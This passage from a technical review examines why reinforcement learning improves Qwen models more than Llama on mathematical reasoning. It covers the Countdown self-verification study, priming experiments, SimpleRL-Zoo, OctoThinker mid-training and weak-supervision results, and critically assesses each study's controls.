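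The average gains are much smaller than the best ones. The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. When P2 learned from its own answers, the gains were more widespread, averaging about 12 points even without the best run. Researchers who saw only one run of each kind could easily conclude that random rewards greatly improve a model or that they do nothing.

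The input also matters. In the experiment that replaced the problems with random tokens, a later P2 checkpoint started at 20.5% accuracy. With the maths instruction, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%, while accuracy without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

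## Does Llama lack the habits of checking and backtracking that Qwen has?

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that reinforcement learning helps Qwen2.5 more than Llama because Qwen2.5 tends to check its work and abandon failing approaches even before fine-tuning, while Llama rarely does either. Their experiments support this well for one arithmetic puzzle and two models with 3 billion parameters. The explanation looks weaker for ordinary mathematics problems. Some models that hardly check their work at first still improve a great deal on these problems, and many of the checks that models write don't correct anything.

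### The Countdown puzzle and the four behaviours

Countdown is a number puzzle from a television game show. The player combines some given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For example, one way to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 is

(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

Gandhi and colleagues chose Countdown because it requires planning and search but little mathematical knowledge. They generated the puzzles at random, so neither model was likely to have memorised many of them.

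They looked for four reasoning behaviours in the models' solutions. The sample phrases below are theirs, and the last column applies each behaviour to the puzzle above:

| Behaviour | What the model does | Sample phrase | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | checks a result | "Let's verify this result by..." | 30 + 4 − 3 is 31, not 32 |
| Backtracking | drops an approach that isn't working | "This approach won't work because..." | Adding to 30 fails, so try 30 − 25 |
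| Subgoal setting | breaks the problem into steps | "To solve this, we first need to..." | First make 8 from 25, 30 and 3 |
| Backward chaining | reasons back from the target | "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." | 32 is 8 × 4, so the other numbers must make 8 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the solutions and counted how often each behaviour occurred.

### Qwen and Llama under the same training

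Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, neither of which had been instruction-tuned, for 250 steps. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 256 puzzles. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1.

Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's solutions became much longer and its accuracy began to climb, reaching about 60% by the end, compared with about 30% for Llama. As Qwen improved, it checked its work and backtracked more often, while Llama did little of either at any point.

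Later in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it reached the target. It presumably still compared each result with the target, but didn't write the comparison down. So a model that writes fewer checks isn't necessarily checking less.

Other work has found similar scores. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports scores of 0.57 for Qwen2.5-3B after 250 steps of either PPO or GRPO on Countdown. Accuracy makes up 90% of this score and format the rest, so the model must have solved at least about 52% of the puzzles. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), GRPO brought Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 56.4% on Countdown and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 37.6%. The gap between the families therefore also appears with GRPO and instruction-tuned models, though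 the Qwen model's larger size could explain some of it.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four behaviours more often than both Llama-3.2-3B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The larger Llama showed them more often than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked.

These starting habits matter because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in a model's own answers. If Llama never backtracks, rewards can't teach it to. But a rare habit could spread if the answers that show it were right more often than the rest. The model wrote 1,024 answers at each step, so a behaviour in 1% of them would appear about ten times per step.

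### Priming Llama with Claude's solutions

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the missing habits were holding Llama back by trying to supply them before reinforcement learning. They did this with a short round of SFT on solutions that display chosen behaviours, which they call priming.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown puzzles for five sets of 1,000 training examples each. One set showed only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behaviour, and the fifth showed all four behaviours. Claude's instructions forbade any behaviour that didn't belong in the set. Fine-tuning made five passes through each set.

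After the same reinforcement learning as before, the primed Llama models matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. When the priming examples showed all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Those two persisted when the examples paired them only with backtracking.

This is a kind of less-is-more result on Llama, since 1,000 examples greatly changed how much the model gained from later training. The experiments with LIMO data on Llama did not include reinforcement learning after SFT, so they couldn't have shown such an effect.

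Solutions with these behaviours are long, and a longer solution gives the model more computation before it answers. To see whether length alone could explain the gains, Gandhi and colleagues made two control sets, one with empty reasoning and one with as many placeholder tokens as the solutions with all four behaviours. Llama reached only about 30–35% after either kind of priming, roughly the same as with no priming. Priming with empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the four behaviours. This suggests that a Qwen model can lose its advantage along with its habits.

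Most surprisingly, a set in which every solution displayed the behaviours but ended in a wrong answer worked as well as the set with correct solutions. This makes sense for Countdown, where a failed attempt can still contain correct arithmetic and a sensible search. Llama could learn how to search from the failed attempts and then learn from the rewards which searches succeed.

### Adding the behaviours to mathematical web text

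The priming examples were Countdown puzzles, so Llama might have learned a technique useful only for Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried a second intervention with general mathematical text.

They first used Qwen2.5-32B to look for the behaviours in 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text. Verification and backtracking were uncommon even there. They built two training sets from OpenWebMath, one from documents with the behaviours and one from documents with little sign of them. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both sets in the same format, with a question, a train of thought and an answer. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, compared with the billions used in mid-training.

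Researchers continued pre-training Llama-3.2-3B on either text rich in the behaviours or control text, then trained each version with reinforcement learning on Countdown. The version trained on the behaviour-rich text performed about as well as Qwen, while the control version improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama.

The paper gives two accounts of the rewriting that don't quite agree. According to the main text, rewriting kept the behaviours in documents that already had them and didn't add them to documents that lacked them. According to the appendix, the researchers told Qwen2.5-32B to include the behaviours when it rewrote the first set, but gave no such instruction for the control set. Some of the checking and backtracking in the training text may therefore have come from Qwen rather than the web pages. The experiment still shows that text with these behaviours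 helped Llama, but it doesn't show that choosing the right web pages would have been enough.

### What the controls rule out

Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both OpenWebMath sets, so Llama can't have improved merely because it read text in Qwen's style or in a question-and-answer format. But Qwen's instructions for the two sets differed, and this could have changed more than the four behaviours. For example, the thoughts in the first set may also have been clearer or more detailed. The source documents probably differed too, since pages that work through a mistake are likely to differ in other ways from pages that state a theorem.

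The controls for Claude's solutions are less complete. The wrong-answer set rules out that Llama just learned correct answers from Claude. But the empty and placeholder sets contained no reasoning, so they only compare Claude's way of searching with no reasoning. A better control would be solutions of the same length that Claude writes without checking or backtracking. All five behaviour sets also included backtracking, so we can't tell whether any of the other three behaviours would have helped by itself.

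Using a model to label the behaviours is a smaller problem for the main result. A simple calculation can check a Countdown answer, so the accuracy of the primed models doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement. The labels matter more for the claim that Qwen had these habits from the start. Qwen2.5-32B's labels also determined which documents went into each set.

None of the controls addresses the reliance on a single puzzle. Countdown is unusually easy to check because the question gives the target number, so a model only has to compare its result with that number. Ordinary mathematics problems don't give a target, so a useful check has to redo part of the reasoning or try another method. A habit that doubles accuracy on Countdown could therefore help much less on MATH-500.

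Training on Countdown also doesn't seem to help much on other tasks. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct only on Countdown and found marginal gains on MATH and on BBH, a broad reasoning test. The paper suggests that the model may have been too small to do better on those tests.

The account also covers only training with correct rewards, so it can't explain by itself why random rewards work on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some bias in the training would have to strengthen checking regardless of the reward, but Shao and colleagues found that most of the gain under random rewards came from the model switching to Python.

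### Other models learn to check during training

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO with correct rewards to ten models from several families, without any SFT first. They trained each model on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, then used GPT-4o to identify behaviours in the models' solutions to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The behaviours were the same as in the Countdown study, except that enumeration (working through all the possible cases) replaced backward chaining.

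These are the results for seven of the models. The accuracies are averages over six mathematics tests:

| Model | Training problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Behaviours during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | easy | 10.6% | 22.0% | verification and enumeration rise 3–4 times from a low level |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | easy | 11.3% | 29.2% | verification and enumeration rise 3–4 times from a low level |
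| Mistral-7B | easy | 5.3% | 18.6% | low throughout |
| Mistral-Small-24B | hard | 27.6% | 49.6% | verification and backtracking rise from almost 0% to about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | hard | 18.5% | 36.1% | mainly subgoal setting rises |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hard | 40.3% | 55.2% | high from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | hard | 45.9% | 61.9% | high from the start, little change |

This confirms one part of the Countdown study, since the larger Qwen2.5 models already check their work often before reinforcement learning and Llama-3.1-8B rarely does. But it casts doubt on the idea that a model needs the habit beforehand in order to improve. Mistral-Small-24B hardly ever verified or backtracked at first, yet its average score rose by 22.0 points, compared with 14.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 21.2% to 75.0% although it never developed these behaviours, which suggests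 that a model can improve a lot on easier problems without them.

Differences in model size and training may explain why Llama learned to check here but not in the Countdown study. Zeng and colleagues used a larger Llama model, and their training gave a rare habit more opportunity to spread. Each step used 8,192 answers, eight times as many as in the Countdown study, and an answer could run to 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024. They also gave Llama easy problems (GSM8K and the lowest level of MATH) and a simple prompt, because weaker models became unstable with harder problems or more complex prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when they penalised answers without the required box.

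Identical training is therefore not always a fair test of two models. If the settings suit Qwen better, Llama may fail to improve for reasons unrelated to checking. But Zeng and colleagues gave Llama easier problems, so we can't tell from their results how much it would gain from the same problems as Qwen. Even with these adjustments, Llama gained 11.4 points on average, compared with 14.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, and solved only 23.0% of MATH-500 after training.

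Together with the priming experiments, the results suggest that a habit of checking gives a model a head start in reinforcement learning. A model doesn't seem to need the habit, at least when the model is large enough or the problems are easy enough for some early attempts to succeed.

### How often do untrained models check themselves?

LIMO gives some reason to doubt the claim that Qwen checks itself from the start. Ye and colleagues remark that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct failed to check itself before fine-tuning, and their scoring formula favours solutions that often use words such as "check" and "verify". If Qwen already checked its work, it is less clear what those solutions added.

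Instruction tuning may be part of the answer. Zeng and colleagues labelled Qwen2.5-32B's outputs before instruction tuning, whereas LIMO started from the instruction-tuned version. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues found that Mistral-Small-24B verified and enumerated less in the later stages of reinforcement learning when it had first had 500 steps of SFT on short worked solutions than when it had had none. Alibaba's instruction tuning could have similarly weakened checking in Qwen, and LIMO's long solutions could have restored it. This is speculative, because nobody has compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B using the same labels on the same problems.

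The two claims may also refer to different kinds of checking. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted how often models write "wait", a word that often marks a second look at an earlier step. Qwen2.5-32B never wrote it in about 424,000 tokens. After a published run of reinforcement learning, the model's MATH-500 accuracy had risen from 10.8% to 91.4%, yet "wait" appeared only four times in 2.4 million tokens. The prompt partly caused the low starting score, so the gain is probably exaggerated. Across 18 such runs on Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral models that lacked the word before training, the median gain was 42.9 points, and "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of them. Related phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" didn't take its place.

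*From Emergence to Control* (2025) similarly found self-reflection in only about 0.6% of a pre-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B model's answers to MATH-500. Some other models do have the habit before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek's first model of this kind, already wrote "wait" and "Aha".

Counting words misses some checks, however. When Zeng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B, words such as "recheck" and "wait" stayed rare, but GPT-4o found much more verification. They read some of the solutions themselves and found checks that didn't use those words. In one, the model recalculated a dot product before using it to find an angle. Qwen could likewise check its work often while almost never writing "wait".

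Labels from a language model can also be badly wrong. Kou and colleagues asked human experts to agree on which of 60 sentences from OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, actually revised an earlier step. By the experts' labels, the estimated share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. One language model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labeled sentences from before the training as revisions when the experts didn't. A second language model's labels were close to the experts'. The sample was small, and none of the sentences came from Qwen or Llama. But if GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini made the same mistake with Qwen, Qwen's apparent head start would be too large.

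A model may also be able to reconsider a mistake when prompted, even if it seldom does so unprompted. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI gave 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2 faulty solutions, usually followed by "Wait,", and recorded whether each checkpoint still reached the right answer. Across six sets of tasks, 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and task set produced at least one recovery, and recoveries became more common with more pre-training. When the faulty solutions were the model's own, only 154 of the 240 produced any.

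One recovery is weak evidence of reflection, and the researchers counted every right answer, even when the model may have ignored the faulty text and started again. Larger Qwen2.5 models recovered more often, but the researchers didn't test Llama. The OLMo results still make it plausible that pre-training gave Llama some ability to correct errors, even though it rarely does so. That would help explain why 1,000 priming examples were enough to change its behaviour so much.

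### Do the checks correct errors?

A model that often stops to reconsider doesn't necessarily solve more problems. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million solutions that Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B models wrote during GRPO training for changes of strategy partway through, which are close to backtracking. GPT-4o found such shifts in about 6.3% of solutions. The shifts didn't become more common with training, and solutions with them were usually less accurate. Harder problems probably cause more changes of strategy, so the lower accuracy doesn't prove that the shifts do harm.

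The same training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 40.2% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and Qwen2.5-7B from 61.6% to 66.4%. This Llama was probably the instruction-tuned version, since the base model scored 13.6% in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Llama gained more than Qwen from correct rewards in this study, and more frequent shifts can't explain the difference.

*First Try Matters* (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained to write long solutions. Once a model has proposed an answer, the reasoning that follows mostly confirms it and rarely changes it. Training improved accuracy mainly by making the first answer right more often. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more than its base model, but that its reflection wasn't necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

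Admitting an error seems to be a better sign of useful backtracking than announcing a check. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) compares a model trained to recover from mistakes with a weaker baseline on AIME 2024. The two models wrote "let me verify" and "let me double-check" about equally often, but the better model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times to the baseline's 60, and "reconsider" 66 times to its 29. These counts don't measure how many of the errors the model went on to fix.

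A model that points out an error in its own answer may still fail to correct it. When OLMo 2 checkpoints were given their own wrong answers to GSM8K problems, those with more pre-training tended to point out an error more often (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of training compute). The correlation was much weaker for reaching the right answer (0.26). The test was hard because the researchers had kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong.

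When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro told a model to reconsider its answer and try again, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points in cases where the model had been uncertain the first time. Shifts the model made without being told to weren't reliably helpful, even when its uncertainty was high, so models seem to benefit from reconsidering but aren't good at choosing when to do it.

Reinforcement learning can improve this choice to some extent. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into partial solutions and let OLMo 3 continue. Reinforcement learning increased how often the model wrote "wait" soon after an error, from 47.1% to 73.7% of cases. But it also increased how often the model wrote the word when there was no error, from 19.9% to 25.4%.

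They also tried something similar to priming on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait". The model then wrote the word about 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and it didn't write "wait" once in about 3 million tokens. The word also all but disappeared when they allowed much longer answers, so the original length limit wasn't the cause. This doesn't contradict the Countdown results, because opening a sentence with "Wait" isn't a method of search. Reinforcement learning may have removed the word because it contributed nothing to accuracy, and kept Llama's backtracking because it often leads to the target on Countdown.

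## Can reasoning-heavy mid-training make Llama respond like Qwen?

Mid-training can make Llama respond like Qwen, at least at 3 billion parameters and with correct rewards. In *OctoThinker*, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on another 220 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and reinforcement learning then brought it to about the level of Qwen2.5-3B. This makes earlier training a more convincing explanation for the gap between the families than Llama's architecture, but it doesn't show that Alibaba trained Qwen on similar text. A later study found that mathematical text did little to help Llama learn from weak supervision unless the model was also trained on worked solutions with the reasoning written out.

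### How GRPO goes wrong on Llama

Wang and colleagues first trained the base models Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B using GRPO with correct rewards. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer, and its scores rose on both easy and hard tests. Llama's answers quickly grew to the token limit. They typically opened with a boxed answer, before any reasoning, followed by repeated text up to the limit. Llama's scores barely improved, and on GSM8K they fell.

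The reward probably encouraged this. A lucky guess boxed at the start of a response gets the same reward as a reasoned solution, and GRPO then reinforces the repetition along with the guess.

The choice of problems may have contributed too. Wang and colleagues used a training set that Zeng and colleagues had prepared for Qwen models, with about 8,000 problems from the harder levels of MATH. On an easier set from Zeng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had improved without mid-training. Wang and colleagues changed the model but not the problems, so their success doesn't mean that mid-training was the only possible remedy.

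### Changing one ingredient at a time

To find out what Llama was missing, Wang and colleagues mid-trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens of different data mixtures and then applied reinforcement learning to each version.

The researchers first trained Llama on three collections of mathematical web pages: FineMath-4plus, MegaMath-Web-Pro and their own MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max. Before reinforcement learning, all three versions did somewhat better than the original Llama, and the two MegaMath versions were slightly ahead of the FineMath version. Reinforcement learning then improved both MegaMath versions a lot but the FineMath version only a little. The FineMath version again began its responses with a boxed answer and then repeated itself.

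Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the text. To build MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, they trained a classifier to select pages useful for studying mathematics, then had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite them. We can't tell whether the selection or the rewriting helped more. But Llama doesn't need text in Qwen's style to improve, because this collection, unlike the 8.3 million tokens of web text in the Countdown study, didn't pass through a Qwen model.

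Next, they replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and worked solutions. Short solutions brought no improvement after reinforcement learning. Long ones helped considerably but made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and sharp increases in answer length. Models trained on long solutions had a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, twice the usual, which may explain some of their advantage.

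Adding ordinary instructions and replies, at just 1% of the mixture, made the short solutions useful. After about 200 steps of reinforcement learning, this version outperformed the one without instructions. The same addition helped the version with long solutions after 150 steps but didn't prevent the later decline.

The team had to change the reinforcement learning to stop the decline. They replaced the bare question with a longer prompt that describes an assistant who thinks before answering. Answers then lengthened more gradually, although scores still fell late in training. They also raised the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 after 200 steps and 8,192 after 320, which kept training stable for all 400 steps. So mid-training on long solutions wasn't enough by itself, and some of the final success came from the changes to reinforcement learning.

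The last of these experiments varied the amount of text. Wang and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved after 20, 70 and 100 billion. The 70- and 100-billion-token copies did about equally well on ordinary tests, but the 100-billion-token copy was better after reinforcement learning. However, the learning rate also fell throughout the run. Lower learning rates tend to help a model converge, which could explain part of the difference.

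Ordinary tests may miss such benefits because most tests of the mid-trained models included several solved examples before each question. Even a model that would otherwise start with an answer box may copy the layout of these examples and reason first, but it has no such examples during reinforcement learning.

### The full recipe

Wang and colleagues trained their final Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage used 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max made up 72.5% of the text, enough for each model to go through that collection about twice. The rest was general web pages (10%), mathematical text mixed with code (10%), short worked solutions (5%) and code (2.5%).

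The team then split each model into three branches and trained each branch on 20 billion more tokens, while reducing the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value. In all three branches, 55% of the text was MegaMath-Web-Pro, 10% was instruction data and 5% was general web pages. The remaining 30% was worked solutions, which were long in the Long branch, short in the Short branch and a mix of both in the Hybrid branch. In trial runs, raising the share of solutions to about 30% had improved the results of reinforcement learning, but the benefit levelled off beyond that.

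These are the scores before reinforcement learning, in per cent. The four-test average covers GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AMC 2023:

| Version of Llama | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 3B, four-test average | 1B, MATH-500 | 8B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.5 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 20.8 |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 34.4 |
| Long branch | 56.1 | 25.8 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 37.8 |
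| Hybrid branch | 64.4 | 30.8 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 42.6 |
| Short branch | 63.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 | 27.8 | 38.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage. At 3 billion parameters, the Short and Hybrid branches then gained clearly more than the Long branch on GSM8K and MATH-500. This may be because their training data included OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of problems and solutions generated from the training sets of those two benchmarks. No 3-billion-parameter branch scored above 5% on OlympiadBench.

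The 3-billion-parameter Long model had the lowest average of the three branches before reinforcement learning, but it finished first afterward and roughly matched Qwen2.5-3B. The Hybrid and Short models ended slightly behind, especially on harder tests.

Wang and colleagues plot the scores after reinforcement learning but give no table, so the match with Qwen is approximate. They applied reinforcement learning to the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models but not to the 8-billion one, and compared only the 3-billion models with Qwen. At 1 billion parameters, the Long branch did slightly worse than the other two, so the best mixture may depend on model size.

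### Does this tell us how Alibaba trained Qwen?

OctoThinker shows that mid-training on reasoning-heavy text is enough to make Llama respond much better to reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that Qwen2.5 responds well because Alibaba used such text, since something else could have had the same effect.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless presents it as established that the results differ because Qwen had "reasoning-dense mid-training" and Llama didn't. But Wang and colleagues knew only what they had added to Llama, not what Qwen's mid-training contained. The guide also lists the last phase of Llama 3's pre-training as an example of mid-training, so the difference can't simply be that Qwen had a mid-training stage and Llama didn't.

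The dates are another reason for caution. The Long branch learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, several months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. The text that brought Llama level with Qwen therefore can't have been in Qwen's training data. Qwen2.5 could have learned from older solutions of a similar kind, but it could also have gained the same ability in another way. For example, Gandhi and colleagues made Llama match Qwen on Countdown with just 1,000 solutions by Claude.

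The inference does have some support. Alibaba's maths data includes synthetic questions and answers, so Qwen2.5 quite likely saw many more worked solutions than Llama did. But we don't know how many it saw, how much reasoning they contained, or whether Qwen would respond worse without them.

A result on newer models fits the idea that Qwen already has much of what mid-training could add. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) tested a form of mid-training that uses reinforcement learning. More of it led to higher rewards when Llama3-8B later went through ordinary reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B-Base, any amount of the supervised mid-training that came first lowered the scores, and the reinforcement-learning stage then raised the average to 36.6%, slightly above the original 35.7%. Perhaps Qwen3 had little left to learn from this text, but the text may also have been worse than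 Alibaba's own.

### Experiments with fully known training data

The most direct test of the explanation would be to retrain Qwen without worked solutions in its training data. Only Alibaba could do that, but other researchers can train small models from scratch and control all of the training data.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, did this with models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They pre-trained the models on mathematical documents and up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct-1 have solutions in code, and OpenMathInstruct-2 has solutions in ordinary language. They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K problems, using correct rewards, and tracked which format the models used.

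The models settled on a single format, usually within one pass through the problems. In most cases, this was the format that had been most accurate at the start. In one 150-million-parameter model, 62% of the answers initially resembled OpenMathInstruct-1 and 28% resembled TinyGSM, but the model soon switched almost entirely to the more accurate TinyGSM style. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct-1 in pre-training, the model started with similar proportions but settled on the OpenMathInstruct-1 style, and its final accuracy was lower.

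This resembles Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote more Python during reinforcement learning, but in Zhao and colleagues' models the source of the habit is known. Their experiments also show why a model's behaviour would be hard to predict even if a company published all of its training data. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same data as a 150-million-parameter one ended up answering in ordinary language, although it had used this format least often at the start and had been more accurate with TinyGSM's code.

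The mixture also affected how much the models gained. Zhao and colleagues trained several 1-billion-parameter models on GSM8K problems and tested them on MATH-500:

| Solved problems in pre-training | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% | 4.8 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct-1 (four passes) | 8.6% | 12.6% | 4.0 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct-2 | 33.4% | 43.6% | 10.2 |
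| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% | 10.4 |

The same reinforcement learning raised the score by about twice as many points when pre-training had included OpenMathInstruct-2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models gain most when they have already seen problems like those in MATH. But OpenMathInstruct-1 also draws on MATH's training problems, and the model trained on it gained less than the one trained on TinyGSM alone, so the form, quality or number of the solutions must matter as well. The models rank differently by percentage gain, because the TinyGSM model doubled its score, so whether one model "responds better" than another can depend on whether we count points or percentages.

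*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) studies how much relevant text a model needs, using 100-million-parameter models and artificial word problems. Each problem is a chain of arithmetic operations wrapped in a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, so the story can change while the arithmetic stays the same. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

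In one experiment, pre-training included problems with up to 20 operations set in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems set in another. Reinforcement learning then used problems of all lengths, split equally between the two kinds of story. When the second kind had made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, the model didn't learn to solve longer problems of that kind, but at 1% it learned to solve even some with 20 operations.

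The 1% figure may not apply to large models trained on the whole web, but the sharp difference suggests that a small share of the training text can determine whether reinforcement learning works on a type of problem. If this also holds for Qwen and Llama, the total amount of mathematical text each was trained on would do little to explain why they respond differently.

Zhang and colleagues also compared mid-training with reinforcement learning at a fixed computing budget. Both used problems with 11 to 14 operations, after pre-training on problems with up to 10. Devoting most of the budget to mid-training worked best on new problems of the same length. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, devoting 80% to reinforcement learning worked better, and a combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. By the paper's own formula, though, the run with only reinforcement learning seems to have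 used about twice as much compute as the run with only mid-training. That would make mid-training's advantage on the shorter problems more convincing and reinforcement learning's advantage on the longer ones less so.

Zhang and colleagues take OctoThinker as evidence that mid-training largely determines how well a model responds to reinforcement learning. Their own experiments support this in principle, but can't confirm that mid-training explains the difference between Qwen and Llama, because all their models have the same Qwen-style architecture and none was trained on Alibaba's or Meta's data.

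### Other families and other tasks

Llama's poor response to reinforcement learning may be typical, and Qwen2.5's strong response may need more explaining. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) mid-trained seven models from the Llama, Mistral, Granite and Nemotron-H families on about 27 billion tokens each. After reinforcement learning, the models averaged between 29 and 42 across tests of mathematics, code and science, compared with less than 12 for the original models. Reinforcement learning without mid-training was much less effective on most of them and left their AIME scores near zero.

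The choice of mid-training data mattered more than the choice of reinforcement-learning problems. When Runwal and colleagues included science in mid-training, later reinforcement learning raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by 17 to 28 points. Changing the mix of reinforcement-learning problems changed scores by less than 2 points. However, part of the gain could come from learning to answer in the right form. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, but Granite-3.3 scored 22.6% before mid-training and 17.3% after mid-training on mathematics alone. Scores this low suggest that the model often failed to state a readable choice.

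A model can also score higher after reinforcement learning just because it started higher. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model began about 2 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and kept its lead through 20 steps of GRPO. Neither model improved much, and the paper says the result doesn't show that mid-training increases the gain from reinforcement learning. OctoThinker provides stronger evidence on this point, because the original Llama barely improved under reinforcement learning.

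Training rewards can also hide some of the benefit of mid-training. *MidTool* (2026) trained models to use software tools, with and without mid-training. The mid-trained models learned faster, but the others eventually earned almost the same rewards. On three other tests of tool use, the mid-trained models were still clearly better.

Llama's weakness seems to be specific to mathematics and similar tasks. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), Llama-3.1 was behind Qwen2.5 before reinforcement learning for chat and ahead afterwards.

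### Can a mid-trained Llama learn from weak supervision?

OctoThinker used correct rewards and thousands of problems, so its results don't show whether mid-training would also make less-is-more results possible on Llama. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*

They first trained existing models with GRPO on only eight mathematics problems, drawn at random from several levels of difficulty. They recorded when the training reward came within 1% of its maximum and how much the MATH-500 score had risen by then:

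| Model | Steps until the reward levelled off | MATH-500 gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |

Llama learned to answer the eight problems much faster than Qwen but improved less on other problems. A language model graded the solutions and marked many of Llama's correct answers as unsupported by the steps given. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama had memorised the answers. That is plausible, but a gain of 10.8 points from eight problems is substantial.

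Llama was also less tolerant of wrong labels. The researchers replaced some correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. On mathematics, Qwen still improved with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama's results deteriorated at 50%. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pre-training data, Qwen's results also deteriorated at 50%. Tolerance of wrong labels therefore seems to depend on how familiar a model is with the subject, as well as on its family.

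Rahman and colleagues then tried to repair Llama-3.2-3B, starting from the version without instruction tuning. They trained one copy on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical web text and left another as it was. Each copy then went through SFT on the same 43,500 problems, either with the full reasoning or with only the final write-up of the solution. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with one of three kinds of weak supervision: eight problems, labels that were 70% wrong, or the model's own majority answers. These were the effects of reinforcement learning on test scores:

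| Earlier training | Eight problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on final solutions | none or negative | none or negative | none or negative |
| SFT on full reasoning | modest gain | no meaningful gain | modest gain |
| Mathematical text, then SFT on final solutions | no substantial gain | modest gain | no substantial gain |
| Mathematical text, then SFT on full reasoning | largest gain | largest gain | largest gain |

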